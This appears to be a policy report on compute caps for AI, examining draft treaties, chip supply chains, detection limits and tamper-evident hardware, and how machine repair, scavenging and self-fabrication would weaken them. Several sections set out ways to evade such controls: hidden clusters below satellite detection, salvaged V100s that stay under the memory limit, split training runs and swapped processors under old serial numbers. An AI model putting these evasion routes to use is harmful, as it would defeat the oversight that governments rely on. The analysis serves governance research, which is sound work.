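# Why limits on AI computing hardware fail once machines can build or repair their own

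## How does a compute cap work, and what does it take for granted?

A compute cap is a binding limit on the computing power, or "compute", that anyone may use to train and run AI systems. Companies that build the strongest systems need tens of thousands of specialised chips, housed in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Many proposals for slowing or halting dangerous AI development are based on this need for chips. If an authority knows where the chips are and what they are used for, it can hold every developer to an agreed limit, much as nuclear inspectors keep track of uranium.

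At present the chips come from a handful of factories, which people run and inspectors could visit, and few chips stay in service for more than several years. Robots and automated plants that could repair chips, salvage them from other machines or make new ones would remove some of these conditions, perhaps all. Each part of a cap would then work only if the conditions it depends on still held.

### Units and kinds of cap

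Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers repeatedly until it does its task well, takes a huge number of FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a three followed by 24 zeros, to train its model V3. Engineers measure computing speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A proposal may limit either total FLOP, which is like kilometres driven, or FLOP/s, which is like kilometres per hour.

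An AI chip is a processor specialised for AI computing. Chips are usually measured against the H100, from the leading designer, Nvidia. An "H100-equivalent" is any amount of hardware that calculates as fast as one H100, which lets a treaty count one newer chip as several older ones.

Compute caps come in three kinds. A training cap limits the total FLOP used in a training run. A holdings cap limits the hardware an actor may possess, or may possess without inspection. A production cap limits how many chips factories may make in a year. Drafters care most about training because they expect the danger to come from the trained model, but chips are easier to detect than a calculation, which leaves few traces outside the building where it runs. In practice, therefore, a holdings cap keeps forbidden training runs out of reach. A production cap keeps the world's stock of chips small enough to monitor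 and limits how far a state could get in the first months after leaving an agreement.

Some well-known compute thresholds in law trigger extra duties rather than cap compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must, for example, notify the European Commission and test the model for serious risks, but it may train as many such models as it likes. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, worked similarly but required only reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that neither regime had an independent technical means of checking whether developers report their compute accurately. A cap would need one, because it gives developers a much stronger motive to misreport.

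Proposals for real caps set very different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals and found that four of them give numbers. The lowest ban on training starts at 10^24 FLOP, another starts at 10^25, and the two highest, in *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, start at 10^27. *A Narrow Path* also forbids any computing system faster than 10^19 FLOP/s, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* forbids any faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, or roughly 100,000. The thousandfold spread in the training limit partly reflects disagreement about danger, but the limit also determines how small a group of chips inspectors must be able to find, so a low cap is far harder to police than a high one.

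### Why regulators look to chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues of a longer report by nineteen researchers, sets out the standard argument for governing AI through hardware. Compute is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in one place and a conspicuous supply of power. It is excludable, because a chip is a physical object that a government can withhold from a buyer or take away. It is also quantifiable, because anyone with the specifications can work out how many operations per second a set of chips performs. Data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, lack these properties. They are files, and anyone with a copy can make another.

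Compute also matters enough to be worth controlling. Heim and colleagues report that the compute used for notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling about every six months.

They acknowledge the weaknesses. Better methods reduce the compute that a given ability requires, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes less effective. Some specialised systems need relatively little compute to begin with. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 FLOP. Intrusive monitoring can also leak private data and strengthen whoever controls the chips, including authoritarian governments. These objections concern whether a cap is wise and what it would miss, not whether officials can count the chips, which may no longer be possible if machines can make or repair their own hardware.

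### The supply chain in late 2026

Counting looks feasible mainly because so few companies can make an AI chip. Chip factories, called fabs, use light to print circuits onto discs of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells machines that print with it. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) note in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that each machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML draws on 5,100 suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses these machines to make almost all of the most advanced logic chips, the part of an AI chip that does the calculating.

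An AI chip's processor needs memory that can keep up with it. Three firms, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI chips use, in stacks that sit beside the processor. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC calls its version CoWoS. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging limited the output of AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became the tightest constraint, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027.

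The last two steps, HBM and CoWoS packaging, are the most useful to watch for anyone counting chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than nine-tenths, by value, of the world's supply of each, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most advanced logic goes into phones, personal computers and similar products, so an inspector at a logic fab would have to sort the AI chips from everything else. Counting HBM stacks would be an almost direct way to count AI chips.

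China is building its own supply chain, and its progress matters for any claim that there are few makers. According to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), Chinese industry has begun series production of immersion DUV machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light and are one step below EUV. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at five lithography machines a year against ASML's 130, and describes an EUV prototype that has yet to make a chip. In October, after further Chinese announcements about EUV, Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, still judged the gap large. Low and colleagues based their forecast on ASML's history and arrived at the late 2030s for Chinese EUV machines on a commercial scale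 and the mid-2030s for immersion DUV. The series production reported this summer favours the earlier end of their range for DUV, but it does not refute the forecast, because five machines a year is not yet commercial scale.

Memory is a less clear case. The Chinese company CXMT has begun to make small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced grade of HBM, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, reported in October that only 20% to 30% of the output works and that the company plans to go into production anyway. A month later, Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found no Chinese company making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. HBM from an unidentified maker leaves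 a small gap in a scheme that counts chips by counting memory.

The case for caps still holds. The main proposals would include China as a founding party, so inspectors would visit Chinese fabs along with everyone else's. A second supply chain would add at most a few dozen sites to the inspectors' list, which would still be short.

### A full cap on paper

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed draft of a cap, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that AI far beyond human ability would probably kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. Under their agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would run inspections. They concede that the political will for it does not exist today. The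 draft is still useful as a specification because it contains all three kinds of cap and gives numbers for most of them.

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must hand over its code and data beforehand and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Further training of a model that predates the agreement is limited to 10^23 FLOP, because many of these models are already public and nobody can recall them, but the coalition can still prevent large improvements to them. These limits are strict even by the standards of 2025, when between 50 and 100 existing models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the frontier to leave a margin for better algorithms, and they would also restrict research into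 such algorithms.

The scheme's main rule is the holdings cap. Any group of chips faster than 16 H100s must be kept in a monitored facility, a declared site where inspectors can check how many chips there are and what they do. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would come near the cap. Because an evader could split a large cluster into many small ones, the draft counts chips as one group if they share a building, if links of more than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work on a task together. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore exceed the cap. A group must also be monitored if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, however slow its processors are.

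States would have 120 days to find all such groups and bring them into declared sites. They would then keep a register of the chips' type, number, location and, where available, serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, evidently because discarded chips may still be usable. Nobody could salvage parts from them without permission.

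Inspectors at the monitored sites could use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, controls built into the chips, and repeat runs of declared work to check whether the results match. If doubt remains about what a machine is doing, the operator must switch it off, and inspectors then confirm that it stays off.

Inspectors track each new AI chip from the making of its logic and memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, until it reaches a monitored facility. A fab that they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. The coalition's council may also cap annual output at a level high enough to replace ageing chips and allow some growth, but low enough to prevent stockpiling. If tracking proves impossible, the drafters mention ending AI chip production altogether as a fallback.

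### From sixteen chips to five years

The limit of 16 chips and the limit of 10^24 FLOP look unrelated, but one enforces the other through time. The time that a training run needs is

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that real training achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and about 40% is an ordinary figure for a large run.

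The advertised speed of an H100 is twice its usable speed. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillions of FLOP per second) for FP16, a 16-bit number format common in training. According to a footnote in the data sheet from NVIDIA (2024), this figure assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips a fixed pattern of zeros, and halves without it. That leaves about 989 teraFLOPS, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, which is also the value Scher and colleagues use to define an H100-equivalent.

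Sixteen such chips at 40% utilisation perform about 6.3 × 10^15 useful operations a second. At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring would begin, in about 18 days, and 10^24, the banned level, in about five years. The drafters get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50% utilisation and FP8, a coarser 8-bit format in which the chip runs twice as fast. Two years is the safer number to plan with, since the draft counts every operation in whatever format the developer uses, and an evader would choose the faster format where the training method tolerates it. Even so, two years is a long time to keep a calculation secret, and the result may be out of date by the end.

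Larger groups of chips shrink these times in proportion. The table uses the more cautious FP16 speed and 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |

The cap therefore works only if the number of chips stays small for the whole run. A group that starts with 16 chips and has 100 by the end of its first year will need far less than five years to finish.

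### Three enforcement tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide enforcement into three tasks and ask, for each, what counts as success and how small a group of chips can get before the methods fail.

The first task is to stop monitored sites from doing forbidden work. Inspectors know where every chip is and can check each one, so a lower threshold raises the cost of inspection but does not in itself make it less effective. If every subtler method fails, someone can cut the power to the whole building.

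Every new chip above the threshold must also end up in a monitored facility. The concentrated supply chain makes this plausible, because inspectors can follow chips from a few known factories and, in the worst case, governments can halt those factories. Koopmanschap and Barten rule out secret fabs for now, since a plant able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly. They expect this to remain true for some years, but to become less so if thresholds fall far enough that simpler chips would suffice.

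The authors expect enforcement to fail first through hidden capacity, meaning chips outside every monitored facility. Finding these chips depends on paper trails, people who talk, and the physical signs of a data centre, all of which become weaker as a site gets smaller. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which look odd on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, everything fits into a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The authors caution that their detection threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this single open analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. However, an owner who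 tries to hide a site could perhaps conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Records are more useful than satellites for tracing chips, but they don't account for all of them. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

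By these findings, physical detection becomes unreliable below about 10,000 chips, more than 600 times the draft agreement's limit of 16 outside monitored sites. A hidden site just under 10,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in about three days. Scher and colleagues call the 16-chip limit "likely to be challenging" and expect to find small clusters through sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians and rewards for informers, with satellites reserved for the big sites.

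The best argument for caps is that controlling chip production makes detection easier. If no new chip can reach a hidden site, investigators need to search thoroughly only once, when the agreement begins. After that, the hidden stock can only stay level or shrink while they continue to investigate. Detection can therefore be poor at any given moment, provided that control over production is good and stays good.

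### Conditions the scheme depends on

That argument holds only while there are few chipmakers. If chip tracking fails, the last resort is to halt production, which works because officials could list all the fabs, packaging plants, memory producers and lithography suppliers on a page. Neither measure would reach someone who could produce usable chips without any of them, so officials would have to keep searching permanently instead of searching thoroughly once.

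Enforcing a compute cap also depends partly on people working in the factories and data centres. Much of the evidence in the search for hidden chips comes from employees who report violations, technicians who remember what they installed, and sellers who keep invoices. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that smaller facilities leave fewer traces partly because they employ fewer people. A site that machines build and maintain would leave even fewer, since it would have no payroll and nobody to interview. Satellite images would show it as well as they show a staffed site, but they reveal little about small sites of either kind.

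A compute cap also assumes that chips wear out. Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically last only a few years, so they would guard chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. A stock hidden on the first day should dwindle, and a production cap that allows for replacement can be modest. Wear also matters in the five-year run on 16 chips, because the evader must keep all 16 working to the end. An operator who can repair chips, or use parts from other machines, can keep a hidden stock running without buying anything that a tracking system would detect.

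Last, a cap assumes that hardware stays as the inspectors found it. The register lists types, quantities and serial numbers, and between visits inspectors rely on cameras and seals. Under those conditions, people would be slow to swap the parts inside thousands of servers, and one of them might reveal the swap. Skilled machines working around the clock inside a sealed hall could work faster and with less risk of a leak. If they could install faster processors under the old serial numbers without leaving a mark, the register would still match every label in the building, but the count of H100-equivalents would be too low.

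## How do repair, scavenging and fabrication each change the number of chips in use?

A hidden stock of chips poses a limited threat to a compute cap as long as nobody can add to it and its chips keep failing. Machines that maintain their own hardware could change both conditions. They might repair failed chips, scavenge working parts from existing machines, or fabricate new chips from raw or basic materials. These abilities affect the number of chips in use so differently that a cap might withstand one but not another.

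### The stock equation

For any group of chips over any period,

change in usable chips = permitted supply + scavenged chips + home-made chips − failures

Permitted supply is the number of chips that arrive under the rules, and a hidden site receives none. Home-made chips are made outside the factories that inspectors watch. Repair reduces the number of failures, because a chip that breaks and returns to service does not count as one.

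If no more chips arrive and the surviving chips fail at a constant rate λ per year, a stock of N₀ chips falls to N₀ × e^(−λt) after t years and halves every 0.69/λ years. At a failure rate of 20% a year, it halves in about 3.5 years. If repair cuts the rate to 5%, halving takes about 14 years. Even perfect repair could only keep the number of chips constant.

Scavenging adds chips, but only until the pool of salvageable chips runs out. A site with 1,000 chips, 20% of which fail each year, needs 200 replacements a year to stay level. A pool of 1,000 salvageable chips covers that for five years, after which the number in use falls as it would have from the start without the pool. Repair makes the pool last longer by reducing the number of chips that need replacing. If it cuts losses to 5% a year, the site needs only 50 replacements a year, and the same pool lasts 20 years.

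Fabrication doesn't run out in this way, but its effect depends on whether output rises with the stock. A workshop that makes 50 chips a year can sustain at most 250 if 20% fail each year, because failures then equal output. If the chips run machines that make more chips, output grows with the stock, and the stock grows exponentially as long as yearly output per chip exceeds the failure rate. Repair makes this easier by lowering the failure rate. A system that makes one new chip a year for every ten it has shrinks at 20% failure but doubles about every 14 years at 5%. Fabrication is also the hardest ability to acquire, given how few companies can make an AI chip today.

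The table tracks a hidden stock of 1,000 chips, with a failure rate of 20% without repair and 5% with repair. The scavenging pool holds 1,000 chips.

| Abilities | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 140 | 20 |
| Repair | 780 | 610 | 370 |
| Scavenging | 1,000 | 370 | 50 |
| Repair and scavenging | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fabrication of 30% of the stock a year, no repair | 1,650 | 2,720 | 7,390 |

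### What longer life does to a cap

Proposed caps on AI chips rely on chips failing, so they would control chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. For example, a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It presumes approval for sales of chips between members, but not for sales of equipment. The longer chips last, the less reason there is to treat the two differently. If a country bought its last chips and left the treaty, 37% of those chips would still work five years later if they failed at a rate of 20% a year, and 78% would if the rate were 5%.

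Repair would also loosen a production cap by lowering the failure rate. Under a fixed yearly quota, the world's stock grows until yearly failures equal the quota, levelling off at the quota divided by the failure rate. A quota of one million chips a year supports five million chips if 20% fail each year, and 20 million if 5% do. Officials could lower the quota to compensate if they knew how long chips were lasting. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, they would have that information for monitored sites, but not for hidden chips, because a broken chip at a monitored site counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

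A low cap on chip holdings forces evaders into slow training runs, where chip failures matter most, and the slowest runs are possible only with repair. Sixteen H100s need about five years, or 80 chip-years, to reach 10^24 FLOP with 16-bit numbers. If 20% of working chips fail each year and none are replaced, the 16 chips deliver an average of 16 ÷ 0.2 = 80 chip-years before the last one fails, so the run would barely finish, if at all. At a 5% failure rate, the run would take about five years and nine months. An evader who can train in the faster 8-bit format needs only 32 chip-years, and at the 20% rate would finish in about two and a half years without repair, or just over two with it.

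### How long AI chips last

Estimates of the life of an AI chip range from one year to more than eight, partly because they measure different things. Owners usually retire a chip when it stops paying for itself, which may happen long before it breaks. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spread the cost of their chips over five or six years in their accounts, but that one analyst argues the true economic life is much shorter. The analyst considers a chip obsolete when its revenue no longer covers the costs of buying, running and financing it. According to the National Law Review, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers in 2025 while Meta lengthened its estimate, and Nvidia defended four to six years.

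A chip's economic life is a poor guide to how long it would stay in use under a strict production cap, because owners discard working chips when faster ones are on sale, and the cap would make faster ones scarce. Goedecke similarly argues in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that if AI investment slumped, companies that could not afford new chips would keep running the old ones, probably for six years or longer. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip that includes the H100.) Better software can also make up for losses. Fortune (2025) cites analysts at Alpine Macro who found that newer software makes Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. At a 20% yearly failure rate, a doubling in speed offsets three and a half years of losses.

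The shortest estimates of how long AI chips physically last have weak support. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts useful life at one to three years and cites an unnamed Google architect, who blamed heat and electrical stress. Goedecke traced what appears to be the same claim to a screenshot posted by an anonymous investor. The claim seems to come from a service that pays industry insiders for interviews, which gives them a reason to sound certain. By contrast, Google has said that it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full load, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Both companies also have an incentive to report long lives, so measured failures are better evidence.

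The longest record comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012. Goedecke reads its survival curves as showing that over 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled third of each cabinet still worked after three years. After six years, more than 90% survived in the coolest positions in that third and more than 60% in the warmest. The six-year figures correspond to yearly failure rates of about 2% and at most 8%. Many of Titan's GPUs began to fail in 2016, after four years of service, so a simple exponential curve, which assumes a constant failure rate, can overstate failures in the early years and understate them later.

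Modern AI chips run hotter and under heavier loads. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s. GPU failures caused 148 of these and GPU memory failures caused 72, which over a full year would equal about 9% of the GPUs, according to a calculation reported by TrendForce (2024). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers when Meta later trained on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, as is usual for H100s, this amounts to one interruption a year for roughly every ten GPUs. Just under a third of these interruptions came from faults in the GPUs or their memory, equal to about 3% of the GPUs a year. Including every fault in devices on the PCIe bus, which connects cards to the rest of the server,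 would raise the figure to about 5%.

These rates probably overstate permanent losses, because a run can be interrupted without a chip dying. *Leto* (2026) cites two production reports in which training could restart on the same hardware after many failures. The share was 22.7% across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. If the same shares held for Meta's GPU faults, the 9% would fall to between about 2% and 7%. Newer chips may have more faults, however. *Leto* also reports that one operator saw 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU on H100s as on A100s, possibly because the H100s had more than twice as much memory.

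Even without machines that can repair processors, a yearly loss of around 5% is already realistic for the chips alone. If the owner of a hidden stock could keep everything around the chips working, the stock's half-life would be closer to 14 years than to 3.5.

### Repair mostly concerns other parts

A GPU needs a working server to run, and whole machines fail much more often than their chips do. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failures at 2% to 5% a month. Many of those failures needed repair by the vendor, which a hidden site could hardly request.

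The clearest breakdown of hardware failures comes from *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a year of running 128 used V100s, a GPU that Nvidia launched several years before the H100, in 16 second-hand servers. Of the 58 incidents recorded, 50 were fixed by resets or restarts and eight needed new parts: five central processors, two network cards and one GPU. If nobody had replaced those parts and each fault had stopped a different server, half the servers and half the GPUs would have been idle by the end of the year, even though only one GPU had failed. One failure is too few to establish a rate, and a true rate of up to about 4% a year would fit the result. Cao and colleagues had also stress-tested the chips beforehand and rejected weak ones.

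Repair therefore matters a great deal, but most of it is ordinary server maintenance using general-purpose parts that a register of AI chips would not list. Eight replacements a year for 128 GPUs is a light workload for a technician or a robot.

Chips can already repair some of their own faults. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 recent Nvidia GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days. When two bits in a stored value go wrong together, these GPUs can replace the faulty row of memory with a spare, until the spares for that section run out. Other faults need a reset or a reboot, and one recovery took 23 hours because running jobs had to finish first. The average GPU server was still available 99.5% of the time.

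Software now also does much of the diagnosis. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 faults in test runs, and their program identified the responsible server in 97.8% of cases. Automatic systems then remove the server from the job and can bring in a spare. Silent errors, in which a chip returns wrong numbers without stopping, are much harder to diagnose. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven machines, and each investigation took from several hours to several days. A site with no staff would need software that could diagnose silent errors, or it would have to discard every suspect machine.

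Some apparent chip failures are actually faults in cheap parts nearby. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* attributes the wave of failures that began in 2016 to corrosion of a resistor on the circuit board that carries the GPU. The paper counts three rounds of rework during Titan's life, two on the mechanical assembly of the GPUs and one on their circuit boards. People did that work, which takes finer skills than swapping a card. The Titan case suggests that a failed board often contains a processor worth saving, which supports the rule in Scher and colleagues' draft that broken chips stay on the register.

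### Salvage by people and by machines

Cao and colleagues also show that salvaged chips have become cheap. The V100 cost $10,000 at launch and about $60 by March 2026, because data centres sell their old chips in bulk. The 128-GPU cluster, built entirely from second-hand components including the network cards, cost about $32,000 in 2024 and would have cost about $22,000 in March 2026.

Each V100 performs up to 125 teraFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, so 128 of them perform up to 16,000, almost exactly as much as 16 H100s. The whole cluster costs less than a twentieth of the $500,000 that 16 H100s cost in 2025. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an owner would reach the memory limit before the speed limit, because 80 V100s with 16 gigabytes each already hold the permitted 1,280 gigabytes. An owner could therefore keep 80 V100s, which together are as fast as ten H100s, without inspection.

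The comparison somewhat overstates how well the old chips perform. Cao and colleagues used them to run finished models, which works better over slow connections than training does. They also had to write their own software to split a model layer by layer across as many as 80 GPUs. On a model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the whole cluster produced 1,512 tokens, or word fragments, a second, while eight H100s produced 19,885. Electricity per token cost roughly 30 times as much on the old chips. A site using salvaged chips to match a modern one on large models would draw far more power and give off far more heat, which would make it easier to find.

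Machines have so far managed only much simpler salvage. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues at Columbia University built bar-shaped robot modules called Truss Links (*Robot Metabolism*, 2024). Each weighs 280 grams, stretches from 28 to 43 centimetres, and has magnets at both ends that grip other links from a wide range of angles. The team sets two conditions for robot metabolism. A robot must grow without physical help, except from robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and other robots or their parts.

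In the main experiment, six links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, and the triangle then absorbed the star. The combined robot crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron by pushing against an obstacle. It then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which let it move 66.5% faster down a ten-degree slope, at about three millimetres a second. Each step covered less ground but took 16 seconds instead of 36, and the distance per step varied widely. In another test, a tetrahedron combined repair and scavenging by dropping a link that had lost power and replacing it with a working one.

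People made the links, at more than $200 each in materials, supplied charged batteries, and shaped the course to help the robot fold. An operator controlled the links from a keyboard, sometimes by triggering prepared sequences of movements. The team adjusted the course over dozens of attempts before the first tetrahedron formed. When the researchers gave simulated links random commands in 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each, 44% of the runs produced the flat shape that precedes the tetrahedron, but none produced the tetrahedron.

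The robots in the experiment had a much easier task than stripping a data centre. Every link was intact, identical and built to attach to the others, whereas a robot scavenging for chips must open unfamiliar machines and test what it finds. But Wyder and colleagues argue that robots can grow and heal in this way only if they consist of a few standard modules, and servers are largely built that way already. Their cards, processors and memory plug into standard sockets, so a capable robot could salvage a GPU without repairing or even understanding the chip.

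### How many chips a scavenger could find

The most valuable targets are the roughly 4.5 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has not traced to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten divide them into 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China and 3.36 million with other owners, some of which are smaller companies that investigators could identify. About a million chips might remain unaccounted for, enough for more than 60,000 groups of 16. Traced chips are not fully accounted for either, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns the chips, and most leading AI developers use chips that belong to someone else.

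Older chips may be missing from such counts. Epoch AI includes only sales since 2022 in one of its methods for estimating Nvidia's installed chips, because it assumes that a chip typically lasts three to six years. That is reasonable for measuring the industry's capacity, since newer chips provide most of it, but scavengers could use the older ones too. Cao and colleagues, whose V100s are a model launched in 2018, expect millions more used GPUs to reach the market with each product cycle. Nvidia shipped over three million GPUs to data centres in 2023, many of them due for retirement after about three years.

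Most proposals barely consider consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude them from their analysis and leave open whether such chips could break an agreement. The two authors expect the danger to grow, because new training methods need less communication between chips and so can run on scattered consumer hardware. Notes to the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It propose recognising AI chips partly by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory. Consumer cards lack this memory, so inspectors who used that test would miss them.

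Robots and self-driving cars carry capable computers too. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for humanoid robots that went on sale in 2025, has 128 gigabytes of memory and an advertised speed of 2,070 teraFLOPS for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, a mode that skips zeros. Halving that speed once to remove sparsity and twice more to reach 16-bit numbers gives about 260 teraFLOPS, roughly a quarter of an H100's speed. About 61 such robots would match the speed of 16 H100s. Only ten would have enough memory to reach the draft's limit, if the limit covers the slower memory that robots use.

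Sixty-one robots would be a poor training cluster, because wireless links are slow and the robots need their computers for their own work. If they could train for only eight hours a night, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 15 years instead of five, even with no delay from slow links. Finishing it within a year would take more than 900 robots. A fleet that size in one warehouse would fall under the draft's rule that chips in the same building count as one group. But officials who counted AI chips by tracking high-bandwidth memory would have no record of its chips, because a Jetson Thor contains no such memory.

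## What can tamper-evident hardware prove if the machine can be opened and rebuilt?

Inspectors can confirm that a register of AI chips is accurate only on the day they check it. Between visits, a compute cap relies on devices that reveal or resist changes to the hardware. Tamper-evident hardware shows a mark if anyone opens or alters it. Tamper-proof hardware would withstand every attempt, but probably no existing device can do that against a well-equipped state. These devices work best on machines that stay as the factory made them, and repair, scavenging and home manufacture each break that condition in a different way.

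### From seals to guarantee processors

The simplest devices come from nuclear inspection. An inspector seals the lid of a server and checks on the next visit that the seal is intact, while cameras watch the machines between visits. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose pointing the cameras at the chips to confirm that nobody adds, removes or modifies any. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) note that some Cold War seals can apparently be beaten, but doubt that anyone could do this across much of a data centre without being noticed.

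A sensing enclosure is a box around the chip with a fine conductor running through its walls. A circuit inside measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone breaks through. A battery keeps the circuit running when the power is off. A tamper-evident enclosure only records the break, while a tamper-responsive one also erases the chip's secret keys or destroys the chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses. The enclosure must let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip without having openings that tools could pass through.

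Attestation lets an inspector identify a chip remotely. The manufacturer fixes a secret key inside the chip and keeps a list of matching public keys. To check a chip, the inspector sends it a random number. The chip adds a description of the software it has loaded and signs both with its secret key. The inspector uses the public key to confirm which chip signed, and the random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

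The same exchange shows roughly where the chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. If the server receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

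Nvidia's H100 already has a secret key and can attest to its software. Early versions of this system covered only one GPU or one server, so they were of little use for checking large training runs. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 central processors. This wider coverage does not settle whether the keys are safe from someone who owns the rack, and Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim to protect against sophisticated physical tampering.

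An operation counter records how many FLOP a chip performs. The H100 has counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and the chip's own firmware can access them. Counting also becomes harder when many chips share a job. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip keeps only a running total, the first adds the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000. Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip pass on a list of every contributing chip with its separate count, which gives the correct 3,000. For a million chips, the list would be only about 30 megabytes.

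A developer could still split a large run into several small ones and feed the result of each into the next as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying the use of outside data that no auditor has vouched for. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted 10^27 FLOP would need ten runs and would wait more than two years in total.

Expiring licences let a regulator control a chip's future use. The chip works only while it holds a current licence with the regulator's digital signature. The licence can be delivered on any medium, so the chip needs no internet connection. Under one scheme Ansari describes, an H100-class chip would drop to 1% of its normal speed when its licence ran out. Another scheme would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to halt the logic it controls. Each block would need about 40,000 transistors,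 so together they would add roughly 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion.

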